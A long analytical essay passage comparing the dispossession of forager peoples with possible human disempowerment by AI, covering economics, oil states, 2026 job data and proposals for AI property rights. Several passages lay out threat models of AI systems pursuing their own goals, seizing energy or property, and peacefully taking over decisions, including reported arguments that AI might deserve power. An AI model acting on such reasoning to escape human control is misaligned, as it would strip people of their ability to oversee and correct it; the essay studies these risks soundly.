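Fast change harmed people's bodies and incomes. Children of the bison nations grew up shorter after the slaughter, and the families forced off Christmas Creek had no time to find anywhere else to live. Around the Baltic, by contrast, foragers seem to have taken up farming over many generations without being displaced. But the bison study is weaker evidence about speed than it looks, because its main comparison is with nations that had never relied on bison. Isolating the effect of speed would require comparing nations that lost the herds quickly with similar nations that lost them slowly.

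The Sámi and the San at Ghanzi are evidence against the claim where land is concerned. Swedish officials took over the tax lands through a long series of small decisions, none of which looked like a confiscation, and the Ghanzi San did not realise for years that they had lost their land. The Cree faced bulldozers within months of an announcement. They formed a common government, went to court, and got the most generous settlement in the table. They also had a strong legal claim and a rich opponent, so the speed of the threat explains little of their success. But a sudden threat is easier to recognise, which gives people a chance to organise against it.

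### Joining in: the Agta

The stockmen and the Ghanzi San took jobs in the new economy, as outsiders had urged foragers everywhere to do, but lost them when fences and pumps replaced the workers. The Gumuz of East Africa, who became farmers and herders early, kept a large effective population. Comparisons between peoples are hard to interpret, though, because so much else differs. The Agta of Luzon allow a better comparison because people in some camps still live mainly by fishing and hunting while those in others work on farms, and one couple recorded births and deaths among the Agta for half a century.

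For *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time* (2019), Dyble, Thorley and colleagues studied ten camps in Palanan, in north-eastern Luzon. They recorded what everyone in a camp was doing four times a day, making 10,706 observations of 359 people. Adults spent 35 per cent of daylight at leisure, 29 per cent on work outside the camp, and the rest on chores and childcare. In some camps all the outside work was foraging, while in others up to 80 per cent was something else, mostly farm labour.

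People in the farming camps had less free time. From a fitted line, the researchers estimate that adults' leisure was about 15 percentage points lower at the 80 per cent end than in a camp that only foraged. The difference was about 22 points for women. It was smaller for men and, with only ten camps, could easily be due to chance. The University of Cambridge's *Farmers have less leisure time than hunter-gatherers, study suggests* (2019) reports that Agta who take up farming work around ten more hours a week.

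Dyble and colleagues suggest that women may take on more of the extra work because farm tasks need less practice than hunting or spearfishing. This pattern may be specific to the Agta. *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, which compares many societies, finds that a shift to fully commercial labour raises men's work from about 45 to 55 hours a week, while women's stays at nearly 55.

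Few of these Agta own rice fields, so "farming" here means planting and harvesting for somebody else. The foraging camps are also part of the farmers' economy. In the four camps with records, people sold or traded half of their meat and fish. They got about 1.4 kilograms of rice for a kilogram of meat, and that rice had roughly two and a half times the calories of the meat. The study therefore compares people who sell fish with people who sell labour, and finds that those who sell fish have more free time each day.

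Settled Agta had less leisure than mobile Agta, and they were also less healthy. *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion* (Page, Viguier and colleagues, 2016) reports blood tests of 345 people from camps that ranged from mobile to settled. Viral infections, intestinal worms and child deaths were all more common where people had settled. Yet mothers who settled and farmed had more births and greater reproductive success overall. *Demography of grandmothering* gives fertility rates of 7.7 births for settled mothers and 6.6 for mobile ones. At those rates, a settled mother raises more children than a mobile one as long as each child's chance of survival is at least 86 per cent (6.6 ÷ 7.7) of that in a mobile camp.

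A way of life can therefore spread even while it makes people sicker, and early farming may have spread this way. *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* also links farming to larger families, though the link is weak in several populations that already farm. Neither Agta study assigned people to camps, so families with sick children may have settled to be near the hospital, which would make settling look more dangerous than it is.

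### Sixty years of Agta births and deaths

Thomas Headland and his wife Janet, who kept the long record, worked further south, in Casiguran. Headland's *Basketballs for Bows and Arrows*, published by Cultural Survival, divides the twentieth century there into three phases: foraging until 1964, a transition until 1979, and then life as landless labourers. In 1962 old growth made up 80 per cent of the area's mountain forest, and by the end of the century loggers and settlers had left only 3 per cent of that old growth. The population figures come from Headland's *Thirty endangered languages in the Philippines* (2003), and the rates of change follow from them.

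| Year | Casiguran Agta | Average yearly change since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 1,000 | |
| 1962 | 800 | −0.9% |
| 1977 | 617 | −1.7% |
| 1984 | 609 | −0.2% |

The Agta population has stayed at around 600 since then. It fell fastest while the forest was disappearing, as one would expect if deforestation caused the decline. But it had already dropped by a fifth while the Agta were still foragers, and it stopped falling after they had become labourers. Headland partly credits Western medicine and the government hospital for ending the decline.

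He blames the decline entirely on deaths. His encyclopaedia entry *Agta* gives 43 births and 45 deaths per thousand people a year, which matches the slow fall in population between 1977 and 1984. Disease caused 80 per cent of deaths. Among men, 21 per cent died by homicide. Life expectancy at birth was 21.5 years.

*Evidence for quantity–quality trade-offs, sex-specific parental investment, and variance compensation* (Ross, Mulder and colleagues, 2016) uses the Headlands' records to compare people born before 1965 with those born later. On the isolated San Ildefonso peninsula, the estimated share of babies who died in their first year rose from 11–20 per cent, depending on sex and birth order, to 29–41 per cent. Among children who survived that year, the risk of dying by the age of 15 fell from 26–39 per cent to 15–18 per cent. Ross and colleagues describe the overall change as a decline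 in survival, but on these estimates survival declined mainly among infants.

Agta on the mainland had more contact with lowland Filipinos and easier access to health care. After 1965, far fewer of their babies died, between 9 and 23 per cent. This suggests that closer ties to the dominant economy can help, at least when they bring access to health care.

Older Agta told Headland that they preferred their present life. They valued medicine, and a day's cash wage bought almost three times as much as the unhusked rice they had earned for a day's work in the 1960s. Their opinion deserves weight because they had lived both ways. But life expectancy was about 22 years, so few of their generation had survived to give an opinion. Headland also reports that at least half of the adults had become chronic alcoholics and that the Agta had lost most of their land.

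Joining the outside economy can also destroy the livelihood foragers would otherwise have. *Limits to Indigenous Participation* describes river-dwelling Agta who disapprove of logging because it ruins their hunting and fishing. They cannot stop it, so most of the men work for the loggers, finding, cutting and hauling out trees. A man who refused on his own would lose his pay and save hardly any forest.

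Joining the dominant economy brought the Agta cash, medicine and larger families. It also took away much of women's free time and left most people in Casiguran without land, and disease was more common in the settled camps. The Agta joined as labourers on other people's farms. We can't tell from the record whether they would have done better as owners, because their neighbours usually kept them from getting land.

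### Who is missing from the record

Most of the peoples in the tables survived long enough for someone to write about them. Derkx and colleagues note that the great majority of forager groups in Australia have died out, as have others in the Andaman Islands. Anthropologists also tend to arrive after the worst years or leave before them. Some records do cover a society during a breakdown. Among Evenki hunters in China, for example, accidents and suicide caused around 40 per cent of the deaths recorded in some groups in the 1960s.

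Groups that vanished are often missing from the record, which makes survival look more likely than it was. Their absence can also make anything the survivors share, such as a remote refuge, look more protective than it was, because some of the missing groups may have had it too. Ancient DNA partly corrects this by adding people like Denmark's last foragers, who left few descendants and no account of themselves. The court cases have a similar bias. A people needs leaders, lawyers and documents to sue, so those who lost the most seldom appear in judgments.

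Individuals also drop out of the figures. According to Headland, 40 per cent of newly married Casiguran Agta women since the mid-1980s have married outsiders and moved away, and their children do not grow up with Agta as their first language. If these women are better off, figures for the remaining Agta make joining the dominant economy look worse than it was. Among the Ainu, the figures may err in the opposite direction, because poorer families may have been more likely to stop identifying themselves as Ainu in surveys. Even the Headlands' unusually careful records probably omit some babies who died. They imply that before 1965 fewer than 1 per cent of mainland Agta babies died in their first year, which Ross and colleagues find suspicious.

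Disease and conquest are harder to correct for. Smallpox killed Ainu who worked at the fisheries, and would have killed many even if they had been well paid. An epidemic also weakens a group's bargaining position, because fewer people are left to hunt, fight or remember who owned which river. An illness that had little to do with economics may therefore lead to economic decline. Even the bison study, which compares colonised nations with one another, can correct only for the harm they shared.

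Finally, ten cases are too few to separate five explanations. The Cree had a legal claim, outside allies, leaders who could negotiate and a wealthy province to bargain with, all at once. The Batwa had almost none of these when they were expelled from the parks. Comparing the two cannot show which advantage mattered most, and we often know least about the peoples who had only one.

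## How far the comparison with AI holds

Many people who write about AI worry that ordinary people have standing mainly because economies and governments need them. What happened to the San or the Ainu can help test that claim, though it cannot predict what AI will do. Jan Kulveit and colleagues build on the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever rebels, because companies, governments and audiences would each have good reasons to replace people with machines.

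### The argument from being needed

In the United States, workers' pay makes up about 60 per cent of economic output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI does the same work for less, a company that keeps its staff loses business to one that replaces them. Young people have less reason to learn skills that AI may soon have. As pay becomes a smaller share of income, strikes and boycotts become less effective, and companies can earn more by supplying machines than by supplying households.

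Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could end. In *relative disempowerment*, people live well on dividends or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy does. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. People might not be able to tell from their wages what is coming. In a simulation that the paper adapts from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for years while automation spreads, then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks.

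Governments need people too, because they depend on taxes from workers and on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. This gives them reasons to run schools and listen to voters, and AI could weaken all of these reasons at once. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He also expects that people without jobs will have more time to protest, and that governments will tolerate less protest when they don't need those people to work.

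The history of foragers supports only part of this argument. The Swedish Crown did lose interest in Sámi land rights as Sámi taxes came to matter less. But life got very bad for Ainu fishery workers and Aboriginal stockmen while their employers needed them badly. People the economy can do without don't always lose out, either. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, who produce little, but who vote and have families. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect that governments would need people less, but they are less convincing on how quickly governments would then stop listening to them.

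The argument about culture is the most speculative. Songs, religions and ideologies have always needed people to pass them on, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, harmful ideas could spread without this limit. An early and fairly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Journalists wrote about it, their stories became training data, and later models from other companies could adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

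Kulveit and colleagues compare the future of human culture with that of Indigenous cultures in North America today, which produce more art and reach more people than before but have little influence on the states around them. The Ainu fit this comparison only loosely because, although they have a national museum, hardly anyone can hold a conversation in Ainu.

Evidence on how AI affects its users is only beginning to appear. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users tended to rate the moderate and severe cases above average, which might encourage companies to train models that produce more of them. The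 study examines individual conversations, so it can't show whether people as a whole are losing influence over their culture.

The three changes could also reinforce each other. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money lobbying for weaker rules. Unemployed people who receive government support become dependent on the government at a time when it needs them less.

### Income from AI and income from oil

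Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI with oil. Some governments get most of their money from oil, so they gain little by educating their citizens or helping them find better work. Political scientists call these countries *rentier states*. Drago and Laine argue that AI could put every government in this position, because a few companies would earn most of the income and pay most of the tax. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. By their figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. They suggest watching for other countries' budgets to start looking like these.

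But some oil states have treated their people much better than others. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s, and each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt.

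Democracy seems to help if it comes before the oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine also cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with strong democracies beforehand did not. Norway is the usual example. A reader who commented on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, another of its examples, differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove anything about institutions. That criticism of the pair is fair, but it applies less to Oman and Equatorial Guinea, or to research covering many countries.

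So the research on oil supports a narrower claim than the word "curse" suggests. A government that doesn't get its income from its citizens' work has one less reason to look after them, and what it then does depends on who can threaten or replace it. Drago and Laine accept this but expect AI to be worse than oil. Oil states still need people as soldiers and officials, and they have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could do the soldiers' and officials' work, and it would not run out. Studies of oil states cannot test that part of the argument, because no country has ever run without soldiers or officials.

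### AI owners and AI systems

People could lose out to *AI owners*, the companies, investors and states that own AI systems and the computers they run on, or to an AI system that pursues its own goals and that nobody controls. When Australian cattle stations brought in helicopters, the stockmen's dispute was with the station owners, since a helicopter has no use for land. An AI system with its own goals would be more like a settler, who did want land. The table sets out what AI owners and such a system might each want from people.

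| What people have | AI owners | AI systems with their own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Work that AI does badly or at greater cost | Physical work, until robots can do it |
| Data | Records of what people do and want | The same, while it helps them perform better |
| Consent | Permits, votes and public order | Legal rights, and an agreement not to shut them down |
| Land and energy | Sites and power for data centres | The same, perhaps in much larger amounts |

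Supplying data gives people little bargaining power, because whoever has copied the data no longer needs them. The San who taught the Kgalagadi to live in the desert likewise could not take back what they had taught. Consent gives people more bargaining power, as long as others cannot proceed without it. The dam builders in northern Quebec did not need the labour of the Cree and the Inuit, but only the Cree and the Inuit could sign away their claims there, so they got a settlement.

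Land and energy matter most, because people need them to stay alive. Duvenaud expects a long and comfortable period in which services become cheap and AI owners have no reason to take anything from anyone. He thinks the danger comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource becomes scarce. A family living on an acre of land might then seem to be wasting space and sunlight that could run millions of artificial minds. He admits this is one of the vaguer parts of his account, and that people might keep collecting a small rent forever.

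AI owners would have more reasons for restraint than uncontrolled AI systems, because owners need air and food, have relatives and neighbours, and compete with one another for customers and political support. They could still do great harm. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) thinks AI might bring abundance and great freedom, but explores an unlikely outcome in which it concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

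The evictions at Ghanzi and in the Kimberley resemble people's relation with the owners of AI fairly closely, because employers there had found a cheaper way to produce beef. People's relation with AI systems themselves has no real precedent in these cases, since every dominant group was human. Wolfe's theory of settlers who want land without its people comes closest, but it is no guide to an AI system's goals, which depend on how people train the system.

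### Comparative advantage

Economists often use *comparative advantage* to argue that people could still have work even if AI systems were better than them at everything. According to this principle, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them does every job better. The gains depend on how much of one thing each must give up to produce another.

Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or handle 20 phone calls in an hour, while a person can do one of either. If the system's computing time is limited, it drafts five fewer contracts for each call it takes, while a person drafts only one fewer. If contracts sell for $10 each, the system's owner gains by paying a person anything under $50 to take a call, even though the system handles calls 20 times as fast. The person gains from anything over $10.

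Now suppose that anyone can rent more computing time for $20 an hour. An extra hour handles 20 calls, at a cost of $1 each, so nobody will pay a person more than $1 to take one. Competitors also rent computing time to draft contracts, which lowers the price of a contract to about 20 cents. As the principle implies, taking calls is still the person's best job, and some employer may still offer it, but it now pays $1 an hour. In the bargaining formula, the AI owner's outside option has risen so far that the person adds almost nothing to it.

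Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that there is something worth trading, but not that the trade pays enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can. People might still find work in sport, entertainment or companionship, but no economic law ensures that there will be enough of these jobs or that they will pay well.

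### Horses after the engine

Horses are the standard example of workers whose wage fell below the cost of keeping them. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, points out that the number of working horses in England peaked in 1901, at 3.25 million. By then, railways had replaced them over long distances and steam engines had taken over much of their other work, but they still ploughed fields and pulled wagons over short distances. The petrol engine could do those jobs too, and by 1924 fewer than two million working horses were left. Clark writes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that it was too low to pay for the horse's feed.

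Feed was expensive because it took up land. *Reshaping the Landscape*, a study of tractors on American farms, estimates that work animals ate the output of more than a quarter of the cropland harvested in the United States between 1880 and 1920. The area used to feed them peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915. A farmer who replaced his horses with a tractor no longer had to feed them and could plant the land that had grown their feed with crops to sell.

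Two parts of the horses' story carry over to people. Machines can work alongside a group for decades, even increase demand for its labour, and then replace it within a generation. The cost of keeping someone alive also depends on what else the land and energy could produce. But horses could not own property or go to court, and their owners decided how many to breed. People can own shares in the companies that make the machines, and so can profit even if the machines replace them. Stockmen and San ranch workers lost their jobs in a similar way, but many survived, and some of their communities later won land in court.

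### The case for well-paid human work

Most economists are more optimistic than the story of the horses suggests, mainly because human workers fared better over the same period. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts that two centuries of automation raised average wages without causing lasting mass unemployment, but doubts that this will continue once machines can do everything people can. According to Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, he puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. These are one person's judgements, and no data can yet confirm them.

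The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that new human tasks have so far appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. He also relies on comparative advantage. If computing power stays scarce, its owners will use it for whatever pays best and leave the other work to people, as in the first version of the telephone example. That work could include most of today's jobs, at higher pay.

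*AGI will not make labor worthless* applies the same reasoning to AI systems at the human level. A reader replied that a company which could run robots at a twentieth of the cost of its staff would have to do so or go out of business. The two sides disagree about supply. Smith is right if demand for computing power and robots stays ahead of what factories can build. But factories can build computers and robots in very large numbers, and if they catch up with demand, the reader is right.

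Some work might keep its value because customers want a person to do it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, gives the "relational sector" as its first candidate for what will stay scarce. This sector consists of services that people value partly because a human provides them. Live music and childcare are plausible examples. The customers would still need an income. If only a few people own the machines, such jobs could resemble those of household servants, and the pay would depend on what the owners enjoyed.

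Even without such jobs, workers' share of income can fall while their wages rise. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows this in a model that combines labour with AI and with ordinary capital such as buildings. Let $\sigma$ measure how easily employers can swap workers for AI, and let $\alpha$ be the share of income that goes to ordinary capital. When the amount of AI grows,

$$\text{labour's share falls if } \sigma > 1, \qquad \text{the wage falls only if } \sigma > \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

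If ordinary capital receives a third of income, the second threshold is 3. With $\sigma = 2$, more AI makes workers richer but reduces their share of total income, which is relative disempowerment. With $\sigma = 4$, more AI makes them poorer. This result assumes that the number of buildings, the hours of work and $\sigma$ all stay fixed. But extra investment might raise wages, and $\sigma$ would probably rise as AI learned to do more of what workers do.

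### Where people today differ from foragers

People already have legal title to almost everything of value, including the AI companies, so they would enter an age of advanced AI with an advantage that most foragers lacked. The BaYaka and the San used land for centuries without papers that an official would accept. But ownership is very unequal, and a family that rents its home and lives on wages has little more to fall back on than a stockman had in 1965. It is also uncertain whether property law would hold.

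People also vote, and they staff the armies and police. Most foragers had no vote when they lost their land, and the people who took it usually had more guns. Any soldiers sent to evict people for the benefit of AI owners would be human, with relatives who were also out of work. This protection would weaken as armies automated, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments competing with one another have strong reasons to automate them.

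Ainu headmen had no say in the Matsumae domain's goals, whereas people build AI systems and can try to choose the systems' goals. This may be the most important difference for people's relations with AI systems, although it depends on training methods that work imperfectly. It protects people less from AI owners, who would choose the goals. The difference would also shrink if AI systems took over designing their successors.

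The hide trade destroyed the food supply of the Plains nations, and the ranchers at Ghanzi gained partly from land that the San had lived on. AI, by contrast, could make enough for everyone. An economy many times the size of today's could support every human being with a small part of its output, but the low cost would not guarantee that support. The Raute allowance costs Nepal very little, yet the government could stop it at any time.

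Other differences put people today in a worse position. The !Kung at Dobe could fall back on wild food, but a family in a city cannot feed itself for a week without shops. People who lose their jobs to AI might try to trade among themselves, with human farmers growing food for human builders, but this would work only if they had land and energy of their own and could afford to keep them.

People who lost their work to AI might also lack outside allies. The Gurindji strikers had support from unions and voters in southern cities, and the Cree could appeal to New York's electricity buyers. Those allies had influence because their own work, money or votes counted. If AI made everyone's labour less valuable at once, there would be no unaffected group to appeal to. But people without work would be a majority in every country rather than a few thousand hunters, and no government could easily ignore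 them while elections still decided who ruled.

AI could also transform many occupations within years, whereas Swedish officials took over a century to weaken Sámi rights. Such rapid change could do lasting damage, as the loss of the bison did, or provoke an effective response, as the James Bay dams did. A threat to nearly everyone at once should be hard to overlook, though people might miss it if wages rise first.

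### The aristocrats who kept their houses

Duvenaud also draws a comparison with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Its members owned the land, had the political connections and could watch the factories going up, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings, who once had absolute power, ended up as figureheads. He sees this as a warning to anyone who expects ownership alone to keep people in control.

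Others draw the opposite lesson from the same history, that humanity might become a comfortable minority in a much larger economy. The aristocrats lost their dominance, but many stayed rich, and some grew richer by investing in industry. The new wealth came mostly from new production, so nobody had to take their estates to create it. Duvenaud thinks they became slightly poorer in absolute terms, but even so they were far better off than people living in a camp at the edge of Fitzroy Crossing.

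The aristocrats had courts that recognised their title and a parliament full of their relatives, while the foragers had neither. People who own shares and land would therefore start out more like the aristocrats, and people who own only their labour more like the stockmen. The comparison with aristocrats also leaves out that power shifted to workers and factory owners because they earned their own money. AI systems would need legal rights to do the same. Without those rights, their earnings and the power that comes with them would go to their owners.

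Some people who think AI will probably take over most decisions do not think this would be a tragedy. They distinguish a violent loss of power from a peaceful one, in which people keep their lives, rights and wealth while their share of influence shrinks. If AI systems come to have experiences and preferences that matter morally, humans have no better claim to run the future than parents have to run their grown children's lives. Treating such systems fairly might also give them less reason to rebel.

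Kulveit and colleagues would still call a comfortable but powerless humanity an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources to ends they had chosen. Duvenaud adds that people can always hand over power later but cannot take it back once they have lost it. This is a good reason for caution even if we expect AI systems to deserve power eventually. The argument is weaker if delay means mistreating AI systems that already deserve better.

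The disagreement is partly about whether the peace would last and partly about whether autonomy has value apart from welfare. The Sioux nations chose the Black Hills over money, while older Agta preferred cash wages and medicine to their old life. Someone who assumed that everyone values the same thing would have served neither people well.

### Jobs in 2026

By late 2026, some American office workers were having trouble finding jobs. In November the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US reported in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of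 the missing workers were people whom employers had never hired, rather than people who had lost a job.

People starting their careers seem to be the most affected. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements open to beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) describes data suggesting that some graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as bad as in a major recession. If companies stop training beginners, they will later have fewer experienced people to hire. Something similar happened on the cattle stations, where employers complained of a labour shortage a generation after the stockmen's children had grown up in town.

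The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the trend chosen for comparison. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the institute's own chief economist, Levanon, used growth from 2015 to 2019 and got a gap twice as large. Hiring was unusually steady in those years, but they were also good years. Neither trend shows how many office workers the economy would have needed without AI.

Other causes could explain much of the gap. Interest rates rose, and companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped replacing those who left. The timing also suggests that AI did not start the decline. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022. ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month, so the decline began before companies could have used it much. AI may still have kept hiring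 low since then. The industries' output kept growing as their workforce shrank, which is consistent with automation but also with companies having been overstaffed.

Researchers who compare occupations also disagree. A payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that in occupations exposed to AI, employment fell more among young workers than among older ones. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* discusses that study but concludes that exposure to AI does not appear to be causing young graduates' difficulties. It notes that as recently as 2017, young graduates were more likely than they are now to work in jobs that require no degree. Official statistics may also miss some of the new work because they are slow to recognise occupations that a new technology creates, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* explains.

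American workers as a whole were still economically relevant in mid-2026. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reported in June that unemployment was 4.3 per cent and that the economy had been adding 114,000 jobs a month. The main white-collar industries employed only about 22 per cent of workers. These figures are reassuring about 2026 but less so about later years. The number of horses in England peaked in 1901 before it fell, and in the simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapt, wages are still rising shortly before they collapse.

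## Whether property, income and votes would protect people whose work is not needed

If employers stopped needing people's work, people would have to live on what they owned or on what a government gave them. Either would help only as long as nobody could take it away. Some writers think the law could give AI systems a reason to leave human property alone by letting the systems own property too.

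### The case for letting AI systems own property

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems should be able to earn wages and own property, because this would give them something to lose by rebelling. Their savings would depend on the same courts and markets that protect human owners. If AI systems robbed people, each would risk being robbed by stronger systems next.

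Assadi's example is Alaska, where property that the federal government doesn't own is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, and Alaska could not stop them by force. He thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would fear for their own property and stop building things they expected to lose. He points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized factories and grain. He says in the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures cannot explain the whole collapse.

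Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that AI systems could agree to take property only from those who produce nothing. People would then lose everything, and no working AI system would be affected. Assadi answered that newer systems will eventually make each AI system obsolete too. Because it will then want to live on its savings, it has a reason to oppose any rule that lets the strong take property from those who don't work. But this argument holds only if AI keeps improving and old systems can't simply be upgraded. Filan thought AI systems might be much easier to upgrade than people.

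Assadi accepts that his argument fails in some situations. A single AI system might become so powerful so quickly that it needed nobody else. A group of AI systems might cooperate so well that its members could rob people without fearing one another. Or AI systems might settle on a rule that protects their own property but not human property. He thinks all three unlikely, partly because he expects AI to spread gradually through companies where people and AI systems work together. He puts the risk of human extinction or something comparable at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These figures are guesses, and Assadi works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.

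### Peace that depends on trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AI systems to be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. But they expect peace to come from trade. They begin with a game in which humans and AI systems each decide whether to attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

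Now suppose the two sides can trade, and each gains 3 from every deal. After 1,667 deals each has more than 5,000, so a side that expects to keep trading does better by staying peaceful. This assumes that a gain far in the future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping the assumption would generally just mean more deals were needed, but it could matter more than that. If each deal is worth only a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, an endless series of deals is worth

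$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

The total exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, even an infinite number of deals would be worth only 3,000, and attacking would be the better option. Frequent trade makes peace much easier to sustain. With a deal every day, peace would last even if an AI system valued next year's gains almost 20 per cent less than this year's. A difference of 0.1 per cent would end it if there were only one deal a year.

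Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases both sides still had something to sell.

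Salib and Goldstein admit that rights for AI systems would give people no safety if people had nothing to offer. They hope comparative advantage will keep human work worth buying, but think this depends on what AI systems run short of. If computer chips are scarce, an AI system might hire people to look after its machines, because people can live without chips. If energy is scarce, an AI system would have a reason to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

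Their proposal would therefore protect people only while they remained economically relevant, and the history of foragers is not very reassuring about what happens afterwards. Traders on the Great Plains relied on Native families to tan buffalo robes until a new process let hunters sell hides without their labor. Assadi's argument is more ambitious because it is meant to apply to people who live entirely on what they own.

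### India and Tasmania

To support his argument, Assadi points out that conquerors with better weapons often left the conquered with much of their property. He gives the example of some Indian royal houses, which kept their lands under British rule until 1948. Indian princes did rule about two-fifths of the subcontinent. But the British annexed several of their states in the 1840s and 1850s, which helped to provoke the rebellion of 1857. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the remaining princes' rights, and Britain largely stopped annexing their land.

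This is good evidence that taking one owner's property can alarm others. But Britain also needed the princes, who governed large areas cheaply and had helped it put down the rebellion. It was less careful with the people who lived in India's forests, whom it didn't need as much. Under the Forest Act of 1878, the colonial government claimed large forests for the state and restricted hunting and gathering there. The princes lost their states after independence. In return, India's constitution guaranteed them tax-free payments, but parliament abolished these in 1971.

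Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything made sense for the conquerors. In his account, the Aboriginal Tasmanians had lost much of their technology during thousands of years of isolation, and the British had no authorities to negotiate with. The second claim is doubtful. In the early 1830s, after years of fighting, the government agent George Augustus Robinson persuaded many of the survivors to move to Flinders Island. The historian Henry Reynolds argued that they believed they had made an agreement with the governor. In 1846 some of them petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had not been taken prisoner but had given up their country after defending it.

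Most of those sent to Flinders Island died there, largely from disease. Other Aboriginal Tasmanians survived elsewhere, including women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands, and their descendants regained some land in 1995. If Reynolds is right, negotiation was possible, but the Tasmanians had no way to hold the government to its side of the bargain.

Assadi also argues that the Tasmanians and the British had never shared a system of property, whereas AI systems would develop inside the human one. The Cherokee are a better test of whether a shared system protects people, because they had adopted much of the American system before they lost their land.

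### The removal of the Cherokee

By the 1820s the Cherokee of Georgia and the neighbouring states were farming much as white Americans did, and in 1827 they adopted a written constitution. *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal* (Wishart, 1995) found that most Cherokee households grew more food than they needed, although supporters of removal had claimed that the Cherokee had made little progress.

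Georgia wanted the land even more after prospectors found gold on it. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president offer Native nations land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own. Two years later, in a case brought by a missionary, the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Neither Georgia nor President Andrew Jackson acted on the ruling. In 1835 federal officials signed a removal treaty with a small group of Cherokee who had no authority to speak for the nation, and in 1838 soldiers began forcing the rest to leave for what is now Oklahoma.

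Gregg and Wishart (2012), in *The price of Cherokee removal*, estimate that the death toll was considerably lower than the usual figure of 4,000. But removal still cost the Cherokee more, relative to annual economic output, than any major war has cost Americans.

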